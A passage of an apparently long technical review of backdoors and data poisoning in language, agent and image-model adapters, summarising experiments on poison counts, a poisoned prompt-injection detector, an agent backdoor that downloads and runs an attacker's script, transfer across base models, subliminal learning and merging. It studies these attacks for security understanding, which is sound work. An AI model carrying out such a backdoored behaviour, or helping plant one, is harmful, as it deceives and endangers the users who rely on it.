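The idea that people can pass on a backdoor by sharing a model goes back to *BadNets* (2017). Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained an image model to recognise US traffic signs, and added training images in which a sign had a small yellow square and a wrong label. The finished model recognised 86.4% of signs without the square, compared with 90.0% for a model trained without these images. It recognised only 1.3% of signs with the square.

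Gu and colleagues then acted as a user who downloads this model and retrains its last three layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The retrained model recognised 74.9% of ordinary signs and 61.6% of signs with the square. For a version built on a model without the backdoor, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor had become much weaker, but the square still lowered accuracy by about 13 points, compared with 2.5 for the version without the backdoor. Retraining had left the earlier layers unchanged, so parts of them still responded to the square.

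Gu and colleagues described the amount of poison as a share of the training data, as most later researchers did. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on that share. They trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models normally get more training text, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times the smallest's standard amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger. They trained each combination with three random seeds, which are numbers that fix the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples.

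The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already meant visibly worse text. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

Adapter makers fine-tune existing models, so a second set of experiments is closer to their work. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. For a given number of poisoned examples, the backdoor worked about as well with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. They got the same result when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

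Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours, and a more complicated one may need more than 250 examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. In a test on smaller models, the backdoors added during pre-training did not survive the later training that makes a model into an assistant.

### Why the count matters more than the percentage

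If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples, the share of the data it needs falls as the dataset grows. Stating the requirement as a percentage therefore makes attacks on large datasets look harder than they are. If an attack needed 0.1% of the data, an attacker would have to write 100 times as many examples for a dataset 100 times the size, whereas with a fixed number the work stays the same.

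Finding the poison, on the other hand, takes more work as the dataset grows. Suppose 50 poisoned recipes are enough to teach the rhubarb backdoor, and a careful author reads 100 randomly chosen examples before training. In a set of 1,000 examples, the chance of missing all the poisoned recipes is below 1%. In a set of 100,000, it is about 95% (0.9995¹⁰⁰).

Adapter datasets are often small, so a few poisoned examples can look like a lot when expressed as a percentage. In one of the experiments below, 25 poisoned examples made up 4.4% of the data. Souly and colleagues used ten times as many poisoned documents, which made up as little as 0.00016% of the training data.

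How much the number of poisoned examples matters also depends on who trains the adapter. An honest author may unknowingly train on a public dataset that an attacker has poisoned, and then publish the resulting adapter. The attacker benefits from the author's reputation but can't choose the rank, training method or seed, or test the adapter before it is published. The author must also fail to notice any of the poisoned examples. An attacker who trains the adapter can poison any share of the data, change the training procedure, and train several adapters and upload the one that works best.

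### A poisoned security filter

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) assumes an attacker with full control. But the experiments use only ordinary training on a dataset with poisoned examples added, so the results should apply about as well to an honest adapter author who happened to use the same data.

The adapter was advertised as a detector of prompt injections, which are texts written to make a language model disobey its operator. Lelle trained it on the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 546 clean examples of injections and harmless prompts. The poisoned examples were injections that began with a trigger and were labeled "benign". An outsider who knew the trigger could use it to get an attack past the detector.

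The table shows attack success on 60 triggered injections and accuracy on all 116 ordinary test prompts. Where Lelle trained several adapters with different seeds, the figures are averages.

| Base model | Rank | Poisoned examples | Adapters | Attack success | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 16 | 0 | 1 | 1.7% | 95.7% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 16 | 10 | 1 | 1.7% | 96.6% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 16 | 15 | 3 | 31.1% | 94.5% |
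| Qwen 1.5B | 16 | 20 | 3 | 72.8% | 96.3% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 16 | 23 | 3 | 91.7% | 95.7% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 16 | 25 | 1 | 100% | 95.7% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 8 | 25 | 3 | 52.8% | 96.3% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 32 | 25 | 3 | 100% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 7B | 16 | 5 | 3 | 25.6% | 97.7% |
| Qwen 7B | 16 | 15 | 3 | 96.1% | 97.4% |
| Llama 1B | 16 | 25 | 3 | 70.6% | 94.8% |

On the smaller Qwen model, attack success rose from almost zero to over 90% as the number of poisoned examples increased from 10 to 23. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed, so a user who ran the usual accuracy test would see no difference. Even 60 successes in 60 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 95%, but the gap between 95% and 100% would matter little to an attacker.

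In the middle of the range, the results depended heavily on chance. At 22 poisoned examples the average was 68.9%, lower than at 20 or 21, with a standard deviation of 22 points among the three adapters. Lelle concludes that some injections teach the backdoor better than others. This is plausible, but each new seed also changed the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data, either of which could explain the variation. An attacker with full control could train again after a bad result, but someone who had only contaminated a public dataset could not.

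Lowering the rank from 16 to 8 roughly halved attack success with 25 poisoned examples, without reducing ordinary accuracy. So a low rank can give an adapter enough capacity for the task but too little for a reliable backdoor. But the comparison is limited because the rank-16 result comes from a single adapter, and Lelle did not test whether more poisoned examples would offset the lower rank.

The larger Qwen model needed fewer poisoned examples. Five were enough for an average success rate of 25.6%, though the three adapters ranged from 3.3% to 58.3%. Results on Llama-3.2-1B were less even, with strong backdoors in two of the three adapters but success on fewer than a third of triggered prompts in the other. Average accuracy on ordinary prompts was also about three percentage points below the 98.0% of clean Llama adapters, so the backdoor may have slightly reduced accuracy on this model.

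Lelle trained new adapters for the 7B model and for Llama, so these results are examples of retraining, not of transfer.

### Which inputs set it off

The trigger was a citation of one section of a numbered internet standard. To find out what the adapters had learned, Lelle put 42 texts in front of the injections, ranging from near copies of the trigger to unrelated phrases. The Llama column gives the results for the two adapters with strong backdoors.

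| Text in front of the injection | Qwen 1.5B, 25 poisoned | Qwen 1.5B, 50 poisoned | Llama 1B, 25 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger | 100% | 100% | 90–97% |
| Trigger with small changes, such as capitals or spacing | 98% | 100% | 69–74% |
| Another standard in the same series, with a section number | 92% | 96% | 21–26% |
| A standard in the same series, without a section number | 81% | 90% | 22–27% |
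| A document from another technical body, with a section number | 20% | 17% | 43–48% |
| A legal citation | 3% | 5% | 45–48% |
| A rare, unrelated phrase | 3% | 3% | 19–22% |

The Qwen adapters had learned to react to the name of the series of standards, rather than to the exact citation or to any citation of a technical document by section. This broad reaction appeared only once the backdoor was strong. With 20 poisoned examples, the exact trigger worked 53% of the time and other standards in the series only 26%.

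The two Llama adapters, trained on the same data, instead learned to react mainly to the first word of the trigger, a common preposition. Texts that began with this word in lower case activated the backdoor 89% of the time on one adapter and 96% on the other, compared with 6% and 10% for other texts. One meaningless phrase also worked, at 85% and 90%, because its first word started with the same letters. Lelle attributes this to Llama splitting the longer word into fragments, the first of which matches the preposition.

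An attacker therefore doesn't fully control what the trigger will be. Training on "rhubarb crumble" may produce a backdoor that responds to any mention of rhubarb, or of crumble.

The pattern was different on the smaller Qwen model when the trigger was a longer phrase of mostly ordinary words that claimed an administrator's permission. With 25 poisoned examples, this trigger succeeded 79.4% of the time on average, and ordinary accuracy was about 96%. On one adapter, replacing the verb or the code at the end lowered success only from 82% to 78%, but writing everything in capitals lowered it to 42%. Texts unrelated to the phrase almost never triggered the backdoor. These adapters seem to have learned a combination of several words, because the phrase had no single unusual word to react to.

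### Where in the network it sits

Each layer of these models has an attention part, followed by a feed-forward part that processes each position in the text separately. To test which part the backdoor depends on, Lelle ran the model with a clean adapter on 30 triggered injections and recorded the output of one kind of matrix in four neighbouring layers. Lelle then ran the model with the poisoned adapter on the same prompts, replacing the output of those matrices with the recordings. If the backdoor needs that part of the network, it should stop working.

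Without any replacement, the backdoor succeeded on 73.3% of these prompts. Replacing the output of the last feed-forward matrix in layers 18 to 21, out of 28, reduced this to 3.3%. Replacing the output of another feed-forward matrix at about the same depth reduced it to 10%. Lelle tested only one kind of attention matrix, and replacing its output in four layers reduced the success rate to 46.7% at most. The behaviour therefore depends heavily on the feed-forward parts in the second half of the network. Lelle also concludes that this kind of attention matrix plays no causal role, but that is too strong, because replacing its output removed as many as 36% of the successes.

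The test used one poisoned and one clean adapter. The poisoned adapter had succeeded on all 60 prompts in the main experiment, and the smaller sample alone can hardly explain the fall to 73.3%. If the backdoor's location is confirmed, the backdoor could be lost in transfer when a conversion skips or mismatches these layers, or when an operator applies the adapter only to the attention matrices. Nobody has tested either case on these adapters.

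### Chat models and agents

In *The Philosopher's Stone*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Dong, Xue and colleagues studied adapters that write whole answers, whereas a classifier only has to choose between two words. They used ChatGLM2-6B, a Chinese and English model, and three sizes of Meta's original LLaMA. A backdoored LLaMA adapter added a link of the attacker's choice when the user asked for more information. The ChatGLM2 adapter, which gave medical advice, recommended a made-up drug when asked for an effective medicine. They measured attack success as the share of triggered answers that contained the link or the drug's name.

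The simplest method was to add fixed sentences to some of the training examples. With 100 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the drug's name appeared in more than 92.5% of ChatGLM2's triggered answers. Without the trigger, its answers overlapped with the reference answers about as much as a clean adapter's did. LLaMA was harder to poison this way, and often about 30% of the data had to be poisoned.

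Dong and colleagues proposed two other methods. In one, a stronger language model rewrites the poisoned examples so that the trigger and the unwanted content fit naturally into the text. This helped on LLaMA, but on ChatGLM2, with 1% of the data poisoned, the success rate fell below 20%. The rewritten sentences varied so much that the adapter had trouble learning what they had in common. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that low success with few poisoned examples limits an attacker who can only contaminate someone else's dataset. Clumsy, repeated sentences are easier for the adapter to learn, but the dataset's author is also more likely to notice them.

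Their other method is for an attacker who has no data for the advertised skill. The attacker takes an unrelated set of instructions and answers, poisons some of them, and trains an adapter on the whole set with an objective that teaches the backdoor too strongly. The attacker then adds this adapter's weight update to that of a useful adapter that already exists:

ΔW(poisoned) = ΔW(skill) + ΔW(backdoor)

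By itself, the backdoor adapter tends to produce the unwanted content even without the trigger. Dong and colleagues argue that adding the useful adapter reduces this effect on ordinary inputs. On the 13-billion-weight LLaMA, with 492 poisoned examples (5% of the data), the method's attack success rate was nearly 100%, compared with about 50% for simple poisoning. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, also put backdoors into existing adapters without the original training data. Keeping a dataset private therefore doesn't prevent others from making a poisoned version of the adapter.

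The backdoors reduced ordinary performance only slightly. The largest drop on MMLU across all the methods was about four points, on the 13-billion-weight models. The link or the drug's name appeared in fewer than 1% of answers to ordinary questions. Thirty volunteers compared ordinary answers from poisoned and clean models and rated the poisoned ones slightly better, at about 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 means equal quality. All these adapters had a rank of only 8, so the weak backdoors Lelle found at that rank don't point to a general limit.

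Dong and colleagues also attacked an agent, a language model that can use tools such as a computer's command line. The trigger was a request to install a common program, which they had GPT-3.5 rephrase in 100 ways to imitate real users. With the added backdoor adapter, the agent produced a working command that downloaded and ran the attacker's script in 86% of cases, compared with at most 64% with simple poisoning. The agent didn't produce the command in response to unrelated requests with either method, though this doesn't show how well it carried those requests out. A second attack, in which the agent would send a deceptive email, worked up to 63% of the time with simple poisoning but was ineffective with the added adapter. Dong and colleagues suspect that the longer instructions for the email tool interfered.

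### Image models

Adapters for image models can carry backdoors too. In *When LoRA Betrays*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) made adapters for drawing a particular object, such as a car, with Stable Diffusion v1.5 and its larger successor, SDXL. But when the prompt put a certain everyday adjective before the object's name, the model drew something else, such as a cat.

Even with 30% of the training images poisoned, simple poisoning succeeded here only 5.4% of the time on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 4.9% on SDXL. According to Lyu and colleagues, this is because the model represents the two prompts, an object's name with and without an adjective, almost identically, so the clean and poisoned examples push the same few weights in opposite directions.

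A rank-1 adapter makes the difficulty easier to see. Let x and x′ be the arrows for the ordinary phrase and the trigger, both of length 1, with an angle θ between them. To ignore the ordinary phrase and respond fully to the trigger, the row a has to satisfy

aᵀx = 0 and aᵀx′ = 1

The shortest row that does this has length 1/sin θ. The length is 1 when the arrows are at right angles, about 2.9 at 20 degrees, and about 11.5 at 5 degrees. The more alike the two phrases are, the larger the weights the adapter needs to tell them apart. Lelle's trigger was very unlike an ordinary prompt, which may be why so few examples were enough there. How hard a backdoor is to learn therefore depends on more than the number of poisoned examples.

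Lyu and colleagues avoided the problem by changing the training objective. Their method, MasqLoRA, also adapts the part of the model that processes the prompt, training it to represent the trigger almost the same way as the name of the unwanted object, such as "cat". The rest of the model then generates a cat much as if the user had asked for one. This requires control of the training, so an honest author could not do it by accident.

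| Adapter | Attack success | Fit of ordinary images to the prompt (CLIP score, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5, clean | 0% | 32.36 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5, simple poisoning | 5.4% | 32.26 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5, MasqLoRA | 99.8% | 31.42 |
| SDXL, clean | 0% | 32.61 |
| SDXL, simple poisoning | 4.9% | 32.31 |
| SDXL, MasqLoRA | 99.6% | 32.01 |

These figures are averages over three unwanted subjects, with 5,000 triggered and 5,000 ordinary images for each. Ordinary image quality falls by about 3% on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 2% on SDXL, which few users would notice. But the adapters differed in size. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, the clean adapter had 11 million weights, the simply poisoned one had 15 million and MasqLoRA's had 28 million. Some of MasqLoRA's advantage over simple poisoning may come from this extra capacity.

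The 99.8% also applies only to adapters for objects. Lyu and colleagues also made adapters for six artistic styles, in which the trigger produced violent, sexual or otherwise disturbing images. The attack succeeded between 75% and 88% of the time, depending on the style and the kind of image. CLIP scores for ordinary prompts ranged from 28.60 to 31.57. They describe the loss of quality as unnoticeable, but give no scores for clean versions of the same style adapters.

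### From success rates to actual harm

An attack success rate describes what happens after somebody has loaded the adapter and entered the trigger. The number of times a backdoor acts in practice depends on several other quantities:

activations = users × prompts per user × share of prompts with the trigger × attack success rate

Suppose that 1,000 people use the recipe adapter and ask 200 questions each, that one question in 1,000 mentions rhubarb, and that the attack success rate is 90%. The adapter will recommend the custard 180 times. Raising the success rate to 100% adds only 20 more. If ten people use the adapter, the expected number falls to about two, and if the trigger is a nonsense word that nobody types, it is zero. The laboratory experiments measure the attack success rate with some precision, but they provide almost no evidence about how many people will use an adapter, how many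 questions they will ask, or how often those questions will contain the trigger.

Dong and colleagues come closest to addressing downloads, because they treat popularity as one of the attacker's goals. They show that poisoned adapters answer ordinary questions about as well as clean ones, and sometimes score higher on tests of truthfulness. An adapter may need to be good to become popular, but many good adapters presumably go unnoticed. The rephrased requests in the agent experiment are a step towards realistic triggers. The experiment shows that the backdoor still works when a request is worded differently, but not how often users would make such a request.

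An attacker usually has to wait for a user to type the trigger. But the security filter reads messages from strangers, so an attacker could send it the trigger directly. The attacker would still need to know, or guess, which services run the poisoned filter.

Dong and colleagues reported their findings to Hugging Face and, on its advice, searched a public platform where people report vulnerabilities in AI software. They found no reports of trojaned adapters. This is weak evidence that none exist, because a user who encountered a backdoor once would probably think the model had made an ordinary mistake.

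## Experiments on whether a backdoor survives a change of base model

The algebra of direct loading suggests that a backdoor should often survive a move between closely related models, though not necessarily as well as the adapter's skill does. Testing this requires training a poisoned adapter on one model and running it on another without further training. Lelle's Llama adapters do not qualify because they were retrained. Liu and colleagues tested this directly on language models in 2024, and a second group did the same on image models in 2026.

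### Llama-2 adapters on Llama-2-chat

In a 2024 paper, Liu and colleagues trained adapters for mathematics and for programming on Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023. They made one clean and two poisoned versions of each. One backdoor made the model mention a certain brand when asked about a different technology company. The other made it answer negatively when asked about a particular politician. They then loaded the adapters unchanged onto Llama-2-chat, which Meta made by training Llama-2 to converse and avoid harmful output.

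The maths score in the table is accuracy on the MathQA problem set, and the coding score is the share of short programming tasks solved in the MBPP test. GPT-3.5 rated how positive the answers about the politician were on a scale from 0 to 100, and a lower rating means a stronger backdoor.

| | Maths, Llama-2 | Maths, Llama-2-chat | Coding, Llama-2 | Coding, Llama-2-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task score, no adapter | 27.7% | 28.4% | 17.4% | 13.8% |
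| Task score, clean adapter | 30.2% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 12.4% |
| Task score, brand backdoor | 29.9% | 30.4% | 19.4% | 10.6% |
| Task score, sentiment backdoor | 29.3% | 30.0% | 22.0% | 10.4% |
| Answers naming the brand, clean adapter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Answers naming the brand, poisoned adapter | 92.5% | 60% | 85% | 15% |
| Positivity, clean adapter | 76.2 | 75.0 | 73.1 | 72.5 |
| Positivity, poisoned adapter | 31.8 | 53.8 | 29.7 | 58.7 |

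All four backdoors became weaker on Llama-2-chat, but none disappeared. The clean adapters never produced the brand on either model, so the 60% and the 15% must come from the poisoning. Positivity with the clean adapters was also almost the same on both models, so Llama-2-chat was not simply more favourable to the politician.

The brand rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that Liu and colleagues used 40 test questions. If so, the brand would have appeared in 24 answers on Llama-2-chat with the maths adapter and in 6 with the coding adapter. Chance is very unlikely to explain this difference, but the individual rates are imprecise. The true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 74% for the maths adapter and from about 7% to 29% for the coding adapter.

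### Whether the backdoor follows the skill

The backdoors seem at first to have survived in the cases where the skill also survived. The next table shows each effect on Llama-2-chat divided by the same adapter's effect on Llama-2.

| Share of the effect that remained | Maths adapter | Coding adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Skill (clean version) | 88% | none |
| Brand backdoor | 65% | 18% |
| Sentiment backdoor | 48% | 32% |

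The maths adapter kept more of its skill and more of both backdoors than the coding adapter did, but the loss of skill only loosely matched the loss of backdoor strength. Both maths backdoors lost far more than the maths skill did. The coding adapter no longer helped with programming at all, but its sentiment version still lowered positivity by 14 points. A user therefore learns little about the strength of any backdoor by confirming that an adapter's skill works on a new model, and can't conclude that the backdoor is gone if the skill is.

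Two adapters are also too few to establish a rule. Even if skills and backdoors survived independently of each other, the adapter that kept more of its skill would have an even chance of keeping more of a given backdoor. Both backdoors showed the same pattern, but this adds little evidence because they shared the same skill data and moved between the same two models. The MBPP scores are all multiples of 0.2%, which fits a test of 500 tasks, so the clean coding adapter's loss of 1.4 points amounts to seven tasks. The adapter stopped helping, but a loss this small is weak evidence that it did harm.

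The amount of poison doesn't explain the difference between the adapters. Liu and colleagues found that poisoned examples equal to 1% or 2% of the skill data were enough. That would be 8 to 16 examples for the maths adapter and 200 to 400 for the coding adapter, so the backdoors that survived better were probably trained on fewer poisoned examples. Safety training might have made Llama-2-chat more resistant to harsh remarks about a politician than to a harmless brand name. This fits the maths adapter, whose sentiment backdoor weakened more than its brand backdoor, but not the coding adapter, whose brand backdoor weakened more.

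In another experiment, on Llama-2, Liu and colleagues weakened the backdoors but kept the maths skill by removing the parts of the poisoned maths adapter that change the feed-forward layers. The brand rate fell from 92.5% to 35%, and positivity rose from 31.8 to 68.7, close to the clean adapter's 76.2. Accuracy on MathQA stayed slightly above the clean adapter's. Removing the parts for any one kind of attention matrix had less effect on the backdoors. Evidently the backdoors relied heavily on the feed-forward changes and the maths skill did not need them. If two base models differ more in their feed-forward layers than in their attention layers, such a backdoor could fade while the skill remains. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the removal on Llama-2-chat, so it isn't known whether this happened there.

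### Image adapters on other checkpoints

Users of image models routinely change base models. Hubs such as Civitai offer many checkpoints, which are complete sets of weights that community members have usually fine-tuned from a common parent. An adapter made for one checkpoint often works on others. In *Customization under Fire*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor in the adapter carries over too, using an attack they call PoisonLoRA.

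Chen and colleagues started from popular style adapters and made poisoned copies on DreamShaper, a checkpoint from the Stable Diffusion v1.5 family. In one, an ordinary word in the prompt added a sportswear company's logo to the picture, and in the other, a different ordinary word added the web address of a made-up phishing site. They uploaded the adapters privately to Civitai and to Liblib, a Chinese hub, and ran them on seven other checkpoints with the sites' own image generators. The table gives attack success on 100 images per combination.

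| Site | Checkpoint | Logo | Web address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civitai | DreamShaper (original) | 100% | 100% |
| Civitai | epiCRealism | 94% | 94% |
| Civitai | UnfazedMajina | 99% | 100% |
| Civitai | CyberRealistic | 98% | 95% |
| Liblib | DreamShaper (original) | 100% | 88% |
| Liblib | majicMIX | 100% | 91% |
| Liblib | GhostMix | 83% | 92% |
| Liblib | ComicTrainee | 100% | 93% |
| Liblib | SHMILY | 87% | 87% |

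The 14 combinations with a new checkpoint average about 94%. For the web address, moving from Civitai to Liblib on the original checkpoint lowered the result by 12 points, more than any change of checkpoint did within either site. The logo backdoor lost 17 points on GhostMix and 13 on SHMILY, and little or nothing elsewhere.

The result for the web address is more convincing than the one for the logo, because clean adapters on DreamShaper never produced the address. When the trigger word was present, DreamShaper drew the logo in 13.8% of images without an adapter and in 4% to 11% with clean adapters. Chen and colleagues give no such figures for the other checkpoints, so part of the logo's success there may not come from the backdoor. The web address never appeared without its trigger, but the logo did, in up to 18% of images on DreamShaper and up to 11% on the other checkpoints after subtracting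 the clean adapter's rate, which a user might notice.

The adapters in this experiment had an advantage over those of Liu and colleagues, because Chen and colleagues trained them to withstand changes in the base model. Suppose the new checkpoint's matrix is W + E instead of W, and the user sets the adapter's strength to s + e instead of s. Then

(W + E) + (s + e)ΔW = W + s(ΔW + N), where N = (E + eΔW)/s

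A change of checkpoint or strength thus has the same effect as keeping the original model and adding an error N to the adapter. During training, PoisonLoRA repeatedly estimates which small error would do the most damage and adjusts the adapter to work despite it. Chen and colleagues prove that this protects against changes up to a certain size, but they do not measure whether the differences between real checkpoints fall within it.

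It is also unclear how much this special training helped. The obvious comparison is with an ordinary poisoned adapter moved to the same checkpoints, but ordinary poisoning succeeded at most about 1% of the time even on DreamShaper, so there was almost no backdoor effect to test after the move. The much larger losses on Llama-2-chat aren't a fair comparison either, because those adapters differed in the kind of model, the task and the backdoor.

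A test of adapter strength helps explain why some backdoors survive a change of base model almost intact and others nearly vanish. With a poisoned line-drawing adapter on DreamShaper, attack success was close to zero at half strength and around 90% at full strength for three of four backdoors. In the earlier example, rotating the directions by 20 degrees left 88% of an adapter's effect, and rotating them by 45 degrees left half. If moving an adapter to another model acts like reducing its strength, the smaller rotation would hardly affect such a backdoor and the larger one would almost switch it off. Real moves also add unwanted effects, so the comparison is approximate.

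A backdoor can also depend on the skill being active. On DreamShaper, one poisoned adapter for fantasy landscapes produced the web address in 97.8% of images when the prompt also contained the word that activates the style, but in only 10.8% without it. This backdoor might therefore fail on a checkpoint where the style no longer works. The volunteers rated the similarity between images from poisoned and clean adapters at an average of 7.3 to 9.3 out of 10 across the checkpoints, compared with about 8.1 for two images from the same clean adapter. The poisoned adapters' images therefore looked normal, but the ratings don't show how well the styles carried over, because they only compare poisoned adapters with clean ones.

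### Rounded, newer and converted versions

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested a poisoned adapter on a quantised copy of its base model, on a later generation of that model, or after conversion. The algebra and the experiments with clean adapters support predictions for these cases, some more strongly than others.

Quantising the base model should do little damage to a backdoor in a separate adapter. Rounding changes W slightly but leaves the adapter's own matrices alone, so the adapter only receives slightly altered input. If rounding errors shift the activations at right angles to their original direction by 5% of their length, the cosine between the old and new directions is 1/√(1 + 0.05²), or about 0.999, and a 20% shift still gives 0.98. The backdoor should therefore survive about as well as the model's ordinary abilities.

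The order of steps matters if a user merges the adapter into the base model and then rounds the result. Suppose the adapter raises each weight by 0.001 and weights are rounded to the nearest 0.01. About nine in ten weights round to the same value as without the adapter, and the rest move by a full 0.01. The average change over many weights is still about 0.001, but the individual changes are much noisier. This noise would affect the adapter's intended skill as well as the backdoor.

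The move to Llama-2-chat is the closest available comparison for a later generation with the same layout, because it also involved further training of the same weights. Clean adapters have kept anywhere from part to nearly all of their benefit after such updates, so backdoors are unlikely to have a single survival rate.

The earlier analysis suggests that converting an adapter by projection carries over a backdoor along with the skill, while distillation tends to leave out a backdoor with a rare trigger. Research on subliminal learning shows that distillation may protect less well than this implies.

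### Traits that pass through training data

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's output that has no visible connection with the trait. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues did this with Qwen3-VL-8B and 100,000 sequences in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), training each student as a LoRA adapter. The students named a cat in 42% of answers when asked which animal they loved, compared with 8% for the original model.

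Amjith and colleagues report that, in the experiments of Cloud and colleagues, a student with a different base model did not learn the trait. A model with a single matrix shows why a common starting point helps. Let teacher and student both start from W, and let T be the weight change that gives the teacher its trait. For an input x, the teacher's output is (W + T)x and the student's is Wx. A small training step of size η, which brings the student's output closer to the teacher's, changes the student's weights by

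ΔW = η(Tx)xᵀ

Multiplying the matching entries of ΔW and T and adding the products gives η‖Tx‖², which is never negative. Every example therefore moves the student towards the trait or has no effect on it, whatever the example is about. If the student starts from another matrix V, the sum becomes

η(‖Tx‖² + (Tx)ᵀ(W − V)x)

The second term comes from differences between the models that have nothing to do with the trait. It can be negative and larger in magnitude than the first, so the examples no longer reliably push in one direction. This is only an illustration, because real networks have many layers and learn from sampled text.

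Subliminal learning and direct loading both work best when the two models represent things in the same way, which usually means that they share a parent. But loading an adapter file copies the finished weight change, including any backdoor, even if the backdoor stays inactive during the move. In subliminal learning, the student model copies no weights and instead learns its own version of the trait from thousands of examples. The failure of number sequences to transmit traits across model families is therefore only indirect evidence about adapter files.

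The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and vanished when they trained all the student's weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. One group of Qwen2.5-7B students trained to prefer wolves named them in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% when the system prompt was empty. A hidden trait can therefore act like a backdoor with a trigger that nobody chose. The paper's title is broader than its experiments support, though. Cloud and colleagues had found strong effects through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method is not public.

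A trait learned in one system can show up in another that shares a component with it. The image generator Qwen-Image normally processes prompts with Qwen3-VL-8B, which Amjith and colleagues replaced with their trained student models. With a cat-loving student, cats appeared 8.9 percentage points more often when the prompt asked for a favourite cute creature. Students with a favourite colour also had the hidden trait in their weights, but the generated images contained at most slightly more of that colour.

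Ordinary text can also carry traits between model families. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told the model Gemma-3-12B to give short answers to general questions and to feel positively about a target, such as Ronald Reagan or Catholicism. They removed answers that referred to the target, trained other models on 20,000 of the remaining answers, and then asked those models to name their favourites.

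| Student | Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

Students trained on clean data scored 0% throughout. The student from the teacher's own family was not the most susceptible to either target, so closely matched weights can't be the main explanation. The text itself probably contained clues that any model could interpret. In a similar dataset favouring the United Kingdom, some answers used British expressions such as "bin liners". Neither filtering out such answers nor having another model rephrase everything reliably stopped the transfer. An adapter file contains no such clues, only numbers fitted to one model's internal directions, so these results don't suggest that a poisoned adapter would work when loaded onto an unrelated model.

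They do matter for converting adapters by distillation, because a teacher's answers to ordinary questions may pass on more than their visible content. Amjith and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in which backdoors passed to students through subliminal learning, and Draganov and colleagues also planted preferences that appeared only after a password. In the experiments with animals and public figures, however, the teacher's trait was active while it wrote the data, whereas a poisoned adapter's backdoor is mostly inactive during ordinary questions. In the single-matrix model with T = b aᵀ, the student's step towards the backdoor is proportional to (aᵀx)², which is close to zero when the input x has little in common with the trigger.

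The amount of data probably matters too. In the experiments with Qwen3-VL-8B, students' representations of unrelated images moved an average of 0.81% of the way towards the trait with 10,000 sequences and 5.44% with 100,000. A backdoor with a rare trigger is therefore still unlikely to survive distillation with the 250 questions that Wang and colleagues usually used, but a conversion with far more data between two models from the same parent would offer less protection.

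## Experiments on merging poisoned and clean adapters

Whether a backdoor still works after a merge depends on the merging formula, the weight each adapter gets and how the adapters affect each other.

### Adding updates or adding factors

Because each weight update is a product, BA, there are two ways to add adapters together. One is to add the updates themselves (with the scaling constants folded into B):

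ΔW = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

A single adapter can hold this sum exactly if its rank equals both ranks combined. For a given input, each original adapter contributes what it would have contributed alone. The other way is to add the matrices first and multiply afterwards:

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

This requires equal ranks and keeps the file small, but it creates two cross terms, B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, that belong to neither adapter. B₁A₂ responds to the second adapter's input features and produces the first adapter's kind of output. If someone merges the rhubarb adapter with a French one this way, a cross term could push the model towards the custard brand whenever the text is in French.

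The cross terms also depend on how each adapter's update is split into factors. Reversing the sign of every number in B₂ and A₂ leaves B₂A₂ unchanged but reverses the sign of both cross terms, so two adapters that behave identically when used alone can produce different merges. The formula in Liu and colleagues' 2024 paper adds the factors before multiplying them. For their 2025 experiments, they chose a PEFT option that adds the updates instead, which they describe as more accurate.

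### Why a quarter of the update is not a quarter of the attack

When people average four adapters, each gets a weight of 0.25:

ΔW(merged) = 0.25ΔW₁ + 0.25ΔW₂ + 0.25ΔW₃ + 0.25ΔW₄

Averaging the updates of four adapters keeps a quarter of each. If one of them is the recipe adapter, with update S + D, the merged update contains a quarter of the skill S and a quarter of the backdoor D. Averaging the adapters' factors instead would keep only a sixteenth of each adapter's own update and add 12 cross terms.

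Attack success doesn't shrink in the same proportion, because the model chooses words by comparing scores. If its only options are the custard brand and an ordinary answer, and the brand's score is ahead by m, the probability of the brand is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Suppose the brand is 6 points behind without a backdoor, and that a strong backdoor adds 28 points and a weak one adds 12. Both additions shrink in proportion to the update.

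| Share of the update that remains | Strong backdoor | Weak backdoor |
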